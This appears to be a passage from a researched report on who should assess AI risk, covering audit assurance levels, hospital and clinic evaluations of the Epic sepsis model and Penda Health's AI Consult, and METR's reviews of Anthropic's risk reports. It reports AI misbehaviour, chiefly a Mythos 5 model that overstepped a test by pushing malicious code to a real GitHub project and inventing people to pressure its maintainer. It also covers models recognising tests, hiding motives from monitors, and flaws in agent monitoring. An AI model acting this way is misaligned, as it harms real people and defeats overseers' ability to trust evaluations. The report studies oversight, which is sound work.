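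| AAL-4, very high | Continuous monitoring, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1 they largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they collect most of the evidence themselves, by repeating some of the company's evaluations and checking that the model they tested is the one customers use, but they still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. At AAL-3 they can look anywhere and follow major decisions as they happen, so they no longer have to rely on samples, though they do rely on the monitoring equipment. At AAL-4 they assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat, as inspectors might when checking compliance with an arms-control treaty.

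Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report one of the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They judged AAL-4 infeasible at the time, so nobody yet knows how to do the audits that might catch a dishonest developer, which is what many people want from an outsider.

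### Are there enough outsiders?

Outside assessment takes a lot of skilled people. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to align or control them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). That is two person-years of work on one family of risks at one developer. OpenAI signed similar agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

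Demand for outside assessment is also growing. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that six large US companies have signed an accord that includes a voluntary commitment to outside assessment of their safety practices. Many of them will seek assessments from the same few groups. Apollo says it already works with all the frontier developers on tests before release. Relying on so few assessors weakens one of the arguments for outside assessment, because a blind spot at Apollo or METR could affect ratings across the industry.

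Brundage and colleagues accept that experienced auditors are in short supply. They propose that specialist assessors team up with large accounting and security firms, with one lead auditor responsible for the result, and that academics who already have many of the technical skills be trained as auditors. They also suggest accrediting auditors and giving them some protection from lawsuits, since a small non-profit might otherwise refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of a legal fight it couldn't afford. None of this will produce experienced auditors quickly, and they warn that demanding more audits than the available people can do well would encourage corner-cutting.

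Assessors can also ration their time. In AISI's scheme, a surprising result in the light tests triggers more demanding ones. This saves experts for the cases that seem to need them, but it works only if the light tests detect the warning signs, and AISI says the extent to which they do is an open question. The shortage of experts is a good reason to reserve the deepest outside work for the most capable models, but it does little to show that a developer's staff can replace outsiders, because hiring more employees wouldn't make the developer's evidence any easier for the public to check.

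### Could a limited test do harm?

A weak outside test might be worse than none if people take it as proof of safety. Financial auditors have long faced this problem, which Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". The public thinks a clean audit means there is no fraud, but auditors promise something much narrower. AI developers' reports make similar misunderstandings likely. As of December 2025, some mentioned outside assessors without naming them or explaining their methods, so the company could gain credibility from a test that readers could not judge.

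Most proposed remedies involve disclosing an audit's limits. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, its assurance level and anything the auditors couldn't examine. At AAL-1, auditors might report that they found no evidence of a certain cyber capability in three weeks of testing through an interface. Findings should also expire when the model, its safeguards or the way people use it changes significantly, although experts haven't agreed how big the change should be. Apollo Research secured the right, in its agreement with OpenAI, to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work.

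These are sensible precautions, but they rely on people reading past the headline. Brundage and colleagues make that less likely by calling AAL-1 an "audit". They acknowledge that it wouldn't qualify as one under some other industries' standards, and justify the name on the grounds that it still provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. That may be true, but a customer who hears that a developer has "passed an audit" is unlikely to ask how much of it rested on the developer's word.

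## The case for assessment by the organisations that deploy the system

A hospital that buys an AI system can run it on its own patients and count the mistakes, without having to rely on a rating from the developer or an auditor. The main argument for giving the organisations that deploy a system part of the job of evaluating it is that its accuracy, and the harm it does, depend heavily on the patients, the settings and what staff do with its advice. Neither the developer nor an evaluator who visits for a week sees much of this.

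The best evidence for assessment by deployers comes from medicine, where clinics record what happened to each patient and researchers publish the results. Medicine is probably also where deployers can assess a system best, since a bank with a customer-service chatbot, for example, has nothing as clear as a diagnosis to check the answers against.

### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that used hospital records to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Based on three sites, Epic reported an accuracy of between 0.76 and 0.83, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

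The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients. A hospital still has to choose the score that triggers an alert, and a model with a respectable AUROC can produce mostly false alarms if the condition is rare.

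Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Doctors were already treating many of the cases it did detect, and only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics promptly.

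Much of the gap between the two accuracy figures came from how each side defined success. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model got credit for predicting cases that doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and ignored scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

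This makes the Michigan study weaker evidence for local knowledge than people often assume. Any competent outsider could have spotted the problem with the definition, but they would have needed the records the hospital held. The study appeared three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Hospitals commonly adopt such tools without checking them first.

### Different patients, different thresholds

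Later studies applied one definition of sepsis at several hospitals, which makes the effect of the site easier to see. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The two worst results came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients, and the two best from hospitals where it affected fewer than 5%. Hospitals with more sepsis tend to have sicker patients, whose readings may be abnormal for many other reasons.

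The developer's figure is sometimes close to what outside studies find. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care, scored 0.79 on average in outside studies, against 0.80 in Epic's own. But results in one network of seven hospitals ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, so a manager who read only the average could misjudge how well the index works in their own hospital.

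In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals could adjust using data on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It did better than the original at every site, and its accuracy broadly matched what Epic had reported. But the four health systems would have needed very different settings.

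| Health system | AUROC | Alert score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The developer can't choose one sepsis alert threshold for every hospital, because the right threshold depends on the patients and on how many false alarms the nurses have time to check. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases that its own threshold of 14 catches, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms at 14. Even with the right threshold at each site, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

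The last column of the table shows how much a hospital's routines can matter. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out cases of sepsis that began in that period. These made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The share depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws blood and gets the result, which has nothing to do with how well Epic built the model. A hospital with a slow laboratory could buy a model with an excellent AUROC and get no usable warning for a large minority of its sepsis patients.

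### What staff do with the advice

Epic's model produces a number, whereas tools built on large language models give written advice, and their value depends even more on whether people read it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green tick if all seems well, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, so a second opinion could help a lot.

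*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This meant about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

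Penda and OpenAI carried out the study together. OpenAI paid for it, helped analyse the results and chose the physicians who rated the notes. Random assignment and hiding the groups from the raters make it harder for the two organisations' interests to affect the result. However, two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

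The first month of the study is the more useful part for deciding who should assess AI systems. Treatment errors fell by only 4% that month, which could have been chance, although the underlying model was the same throughout. Penda could find out why because it had also run the tool silently for the other clinicians, recording alerts without showing them. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the warnings were resolving the problems hardly more often than clinicians who couldn't.

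Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the tool had become slow because so many people were using it at once, and that some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda sped up the software, coached people and showed each clinician how their record compared with their colleagues'. Unresolved red alerts then fell to about 20% of visits, but stayed near 40% in the comparison group. No test of GPT-4o at OpenAI's offices would have found these problems, and Penda's own testing before the launch had missed the slowness.

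One of the failures may have contributed to an infant's death during the first month. The infant had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that stage the alerts did not always appear on screen, and Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them. Korom and colleagues judged the death potentially preventable. They made the same judgement about a death in the comparison group, where the silent tool had flagged a young adult's chest pain.

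Staff can also trust a system too much. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024, when Penda's clinicians had to press a button to ask an earlier version of the tool for advice. The physicians considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%), and in 67 of those the clinician had adopted at least part of it. Follow-up found that the potentially harmful advice had not harmed any patients. Yet in 62% of all the consultations, the clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool, even though the physicians usually thought its advice was good.

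Some of the tool's mistakes involved local abbreviations and conditions. It read "FGC", which Penda's clinicians use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though slightly lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A Kenyan clinician would catch both errors immediately, but an expert evaluator in San Francisco could easily miss the oxygen error and would have no particular reason to test the abbreviation.

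An organisation that runs a tool before showing staff its output can measure the tool's accuracy separately from how staff react to it. Uganda's health ministry and its partners did this for four months with a tool for assessing fevers, hiding its assessments from village health workers, according to iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*. The tool and the workers reportedly agreed very often, though nobody has published a figure. The pilot also had supply shortages, unreliable connections and underperforming devices, which would limit even a perfect model.

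### Results that go out of date

An assessment made at launch can become wrong without anyone changing the model. In Penda's study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and barely changed among those who couldn't. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered them. The tool was therefore soon reviewing better notes than at launch, so a test on the old notes would give a poor estimate of how much it still helped.

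An alert can also distort the measure used to judge it. In the 2026 study of Epic's model, sepsis is defined partly by whether a doctor ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts the doctor to order them, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which would make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after each hospital introduced the new version, and found no significant change. They needed the hospitals' historical records to make this comparison.

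The product itself can also change. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, almost three years after its replacement came out, so a favourable study of the new version was little evidence of how well theirs worked. Penda designed AI Consult so that GPT-4o could easily be swapped for another model, but a new model might apply a different standard for red alerts, and Penda would have to check the thresholds again.

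### Better notes, but healthier patients?

Deployers' greatest advantage should be that they can see what happens to people after the system is used, but following people up is difficult. Penda called patients eight days after their visits but reached fewer than 40% of them. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

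A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was designed to settle the question. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The authors included Penda employees but no OpenAI employees.

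Independent physicians again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show a benefit. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, which readers could easily mistake for the raw result. Bilal Mateen of PATH, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

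Unlike Penda in the earlier study, the trial's organisers had added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool. Physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians had fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases. The tool might therefore do more for patients in a clinic that pushed its staff to use it, but this is a guess that would take another large trial to test.

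Some of the outcomes that a clinic observes most easily can mislead it. In Penda's first study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received medicine that a physician judged inappropriate. Patients seem to like leaving with a prescription. A clinic that assessed its AI tool by how many patients came back might conclude that a tool which cut unnecessary prescriptions was making care worse.

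### What the partner stands to gain

Penda had also checked the earlier version of AI Consult. Its quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and rated none of the advice as unsafe, though one case had too little information to score. The physicians in the later review found potentially harmful advice 7.8% of the time. At that rate, the chance of finding none in Penda's 99 scored cases would have been about one in 3,000. The two groups must therefore have applied different standards or reviewed rather different material. The material may have differed because Penda did its audit early in the rollout.

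The audit mattered because it helped give Penda's leaders the confidence to expand the tool. They had paid to build it and believed in it, which is a reason to be generous when scoring a doubtful case. It would be unfair to make too much of this, because Penda then went further than most deployers do. It let outside researchers examine its records, and several of its employees put their names to the less flattering result.

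A customer who buys a finished product may have similar reasons not to look for faults. US regulators judge hospitals partly on how they handle sepsis, so a hospital wants to be able to show that it is acting on sepsis. A hospital that finds a problem with the tool must also repair it, replace it or explain why it is still using it. If the supplier's contract forbids the customer to publish test results, the next hospital has to discover the same fault for itself.

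Distributors have a more direct interest, because they earn money when other organisations use the model. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. The two companies have had a joint Deployment Safety Board. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* describes the board as reviewing frontier models before release. Microsoft says the companies established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment. The reviews include work to discover what the model can do.

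A board like this lets a deployment partner ask for evidence while a release can still change, which a clinic or an ordinary customer cannot do. Microsoft also has a reputation to protect with the businesses that buy from it. But both companies represented on the board profit from a launch, and a rule about when the board meets doesn't show how often it has objected. The board is closer to a second internal review than to an independent one, and as a distributor Microsoft learns little about what happens inside a particular hospital or bank.

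Even when deployers publish unfavourable findings, the developer may change little in response. Epic's second sepsis model corrected several weaknesses that critics had found in the first, and hospitals could adjust it to their own patients. The criticism may have prompted these changes, or Epic may have been planning them anyway. Penda's findings led to quick improvements largely because Penda controlled the tool and could rewrite its instructions and thresholds itself. Clear public examples of a deployer's findings changing a frontier developer's safety rating are hard to find.

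### What a deployer can't see

Even a large deployment is too small to reveal rare harms. Reviewers did not attribute any of the 33 serious adverse events in the Kenyan trial to AI Consult. But only 4,693 of the patients in the main analysis had a clinician with the tool, and a harm that struck one patient in 10,000 would more likely than not have been absent from that group. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial had too few patients to rule out such harms. Pooling results from many sites would help detect harms this rare. It wouldn't help much with the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's or OpenAI's ratings, because nobody wants to wait for the first case.

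Deployers have one advantage in judging how a model behaves. Their patients and customers are real, so a model that acts differently when it detects signs of a test is less likely to find any. But deployers see only the situations that arise in their own work. AI Consult comments on medical notes and can't plant a security flaw in its developer's code. Years of good behaviour in Nairobi would be useful evidence about that tool, but almost none about whether the same model would be safe as a programmer inside an AI company. A clinic also usually can't examine a model's activations, so it may notice that the advice has become worse without being able to tell why.

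Deployers are also badly placed to notice harm to people who aren't their patients, customers or staff. False sepsis alarms, for example, can lead doctors to prescribe antibiotics that patients don't need. Most of those patients will go home well, so the hospital may see little wrong. But unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, which can infect people who have never been near the hospital. The hospital's records wouldn't link those infections to the alerts.

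## Whether insiders and outsiders reach different ratings

The simplest way to compare insiders' judgements with outsiders' is to give both groups the same document. Anthropic did this in 2025 with its pilot sabotage report, in which Bowman and colleagues rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for the company's Stress-Testing Team, METR reviewed it from outside, and Anthropic published both reviews alongside it. Both teams of reviewers accepted the rating of "very low, but not fully negligible" but doubted parts of the argument.

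METR began its review on 20 August 2025, and soon afterwards Anthropic gave it a draft of the internal review. METR's staff therefore knew what the insiders thought before finishing their own assessment, which makes the agreement between the two reviews a little less impressive.

### What METR disputed in the pilot report

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR graded 16 of Anthropic's claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. Nine of the claims each covered one way a model might do serious damage, such as planting flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models, and METR accepted that Opus 4 added little risk through any of them. METR commented more on three broader claims that support the whole case.

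| What Anthropic claimed about Opus 4 | METR's verdict | One of METR's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Agrees | A very expensive harness might let it do hour-long software tasks reliably |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agrees | It might hide simple bad motives by never writing them down |
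| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | Mostly agrees | The alignment tests might have missed such goals if the model recognised the tests |

Anthropic argued that a model would have to plan sabotage in writing, where monitoring would probably reveal it. METR mostly accepted this for complicated plans, but thought a model might also act on a bad motive by something like instinct. Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught during training, which could have taught the model to cheat when it saw a chance and to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning. The model might also have learned to recognise a test without writing that down, in which case its test results would look reassuring whether or not it was safe.

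METR still considered this unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. It classed the problem as "significant", meaning that it added real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion. METR listed three significant issues, nine minor ones and no critical ones. One of the minor issues was that Anthropic had given too much weight to an experiment in which auditors found the faults in a deliberately misaligned model. METR wasn't surprised that the auditors had found them, because the faults were so broad and common, and it wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch something rarer and more subtle.

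These counts understate how much the two sides disagreed at first. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then revised its report to address many of them, while METR added some new issues. The two organisations had been discussing the documents for two months before anyone outside could compare them.

One of METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct its evidence. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model to keep bad thoughts out of its written reasoning, and Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR couldn't check some other answers. It managed to interview only one employee about whether the company's written answers were accurate, and it couldn't verify Anthropic's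 estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

Two assessors can disagree about a model's test score, which evidence to use, what that evidence implies, or the final rating. METR and Anthropic disagreed here mostly about what the evidence implied. METR worked from documents, written answers and conversations. It didn't repeat Anthropic's tests, so its review couldn't show whether an outsider would have got the same scores.

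When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it again accepted a rating of very low but not negligible, and again questioned how well Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect misbehaviour. This time it also drew on its own measurements of the model's abilities, including early results from tests it had not yet released.

### A rating that METR accepted on other evidence

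METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. If a model could do a research team's work unaided, dangerous discoveries might come faster than people could prepare for them. Anthropic had rated the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field as very low, based largely on a survey of how its own staff used the model.

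METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In a 2025 METR trial, for example, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey.

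METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had concentrated on whether the model could fully automate research. But a model that greatly speeds up human researchers could cause some of the same problems while people still do part of the work, so showing that full automation is far off doesn't rule those problems out.

METR said it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of what people had learned since Opus 4.6 was released in February. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any important field. Anthropic planned to revise the section, and METR updated its review to reflect the changes. METR still considered the support for the rating inadequate in the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section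 in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The two ratings agree completely, but comparing only the ratings would miss that Anthropic's evidence didn't justify its conclusion. The same method could produce a wrong rating for a more capable model. Some of METR's confidence also came from hindsight, because by May it had three months of experience with a released model. Anthropic's staff couldn't have had that experience when they wrote the report, so the case is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about who predicts better.

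### The reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report separately. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review of the misalignment section, published on 20 October, "relatively lightweight". According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the report's methods but agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low.

By then, the company had moved closer to one of METR's earlier positions. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its August assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR had raised much the same objection to the pilot report ten months before. Anthropic might have reached this view without METR, since its own staff had meanwhile found signs of test awareness inside Claude Mythos Preview.

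For METR's deeper investigation of the section on automated research, Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

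This is the closest METR has come to disputing a rating in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. The two parts of its verdict are compatible, because an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low. But decisions also depend on whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold, and a company that notices late has less time to prepare, even if it is right about the present danger.

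METR also estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A few days after METR published the estimate, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. thezvi agreed, at least tentatively, with Anthropic's other safety ratings, but objected to this one because METR's estimate made such confidence unjustified. The estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Anthropic could therefore be right about Mythos 5.2 even if METR's figure is correct, but it would need to explain why the difference between the models matters.

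### Two investigations of one incident

In a risk report, the developer chooses the evidence and makes the first argument, but after an incident, insiders and outsiders have the same evidence to work from. When Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AISI, AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and they published separate accounts on the same day in October 2026.

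In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic explains that AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the attack failed.

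Anthropic's staff replayed the run from a point before the attack to measure how often the model would attack again. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions. AISI repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it could harm them but continued anyway. Its written reasoning also frequently treated real targets as simulated, which provided a justification for continuing.

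Using different experiments, both teams found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They agreed that newer models had behaved better but disagreed about why. One explanation is that training had improved, in which case the newer models should also be safer in ordinary use. The other is that the newer models were better at noticing a test, in which case their good results may be weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. The developer and the outsider could therefore give the newer models the same score and still have good reason to rate them differently.

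AISI was a less neutral outsider here than it usually is, because it shared some responsibility with Anthropic for what happened. It had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests but no longer is. This may make their agreement more convincing, because both published findings that reflected badly on the model, and Anthropic would have benefited from blaming the test.

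### How outsiders change what insiders find

Comparing final ratings can miss some of an outsider's influence, because an outside review may change the evidence before either side gives a rating. METR's question about training pressure had this effect in 2025. Another example is the fourth break-in by a Claude model, which Anthropic's staff found while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic had used an AI agent for its July search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In the wider search that followed, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a filter had flagged for signs of an internet connection, such as public web addresses.

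In both cases, Anthropic's staff found the mistake, using access that METR didn't have. METR shouldn't be credited with discovering the break-in, but nobody can say whether Anthropic would have found it without METR.

Sometimes outsiders find the problem directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported a similar result from three weeks of testing at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Faults like these justify less confidence in a rating that depends on monitoring, but they don't necessarily change the rating, because a company can fix them or rely on other safeguards.

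### Rivals' scores and independent scores

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models using its own methods. Anthropic ran the same tests on its own models and on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 and o4-mini generally behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more willing to help with simulated misuse.

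OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept their errors down. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong. The same scores could lead to different ratings, because a company that cares most about avoiding mistakes might prefer the Claude models, while one that wants a useful answer might prefer OpenAI's.

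Neither company simply gave its own models the best marks, which is evidence against crude favouritism. But each had reason to be tactful because the other was testing its models, and each knew the other's models less well than its own. The exchange mostly compared different models on one company's tests, whereas a good check for bias would have two assessors test the same model in the same way.

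Benchmarks come closer to this, but the conditions are still rarely identical. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research group that developed the benchmark, tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

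OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that was close to Epoch's, so the gap between the two headline figures does not by itself show that OpenAI exaggerated. Both headline figures may have been accurate measures of different things, one of the best that an early version could do with a lot of computing and the other of what customers were getting. OpenAI's fault was to present the higher figure so prominently that people took it as a description of the product.

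### What developers leave out of their reports

Developers and outsiders also differ in which subjects they examine. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 developer reports issued at model release with 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who had tested both their own models and other companies'.

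Reuel and colleagues scored how fully each source reported on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- differences in performance between groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

"Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?" found that developers' reports on social impacts were sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only a developer can say with authority where its training data came from, what the model cost, what infrastructure it used and how it treated the workers who moderated content. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless these would help people adopt the product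 or a rule required them.

The study measured how much each source reported, not whether the results were favourable, so it doesn't prove that developers rate themselves too generously. A company that publishes a thorough but flattering bias test scores higher than one that publishes nothing about bias, even if the second company's model is perfectly fair. Developers may leave out tests because they expect to fail them, which would seriously bias the choice of evidence, or because they never ran them or think customers won't read the results.

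The way the studies were selected also favours outsiders. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies on each of the seven subjects and kept only the peer-reviewed papers they found, which were bound to discuss their subject in some depth. A developer's release report has to describe an entire model, and nobody selected it for its coverage of hate speech or carbon emissions. To find out whether developers score themselves generously, researchers would need both sides' results for the same model on the same test.

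The study also barely covers the catastrophic risks in METR's reviews. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with groups such as METR, Apollo Research and AISI because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. So an outsider and a developer can agree that a model is unlikely to cause a disaster while both know very little about whether it treats people fairly.

### Who takes part in these comparisons

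Most of the detailed comparisons involve one developer, Anthropic, and one outside assessor, METR. Anthropic volunteered its reports for review, and a company that expected a harsh verdict could decline. METR's broader study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which agreed to take part. An outsider might have rated the developers that stayed out very differently from how their own staff would.

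Developers also tend to invite assessors whose expertise they respect, and those people often share the company's ideas about which risks matter and how to test for them. A reviewer from another background might have rejected the whole approach, whereas METR disputed only parts of it. Anthropic had the power to veto or redact the October 2026 review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

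Agreement was also easier because most of the rated models probably couldn't cause a catastrophe on their own. METR was confident about Opus 4 partly because the model was limited. Almost any careful assessor might have reached the same rating, so the agreement doesn't tell us much about how insiders and outsiders would rate a difficult case. By August 2026, Anthropic's own senior staff were divided over whether the risk was low or very low.

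Incidents distort the sample in the opposite direction. AISI and Anthropic investigated Mythos 5 because it had already done something alarming, so their findings don't show how a model typically behaves. Investigators also start out knowing that something went wrong, which makes warning signs easier to find.

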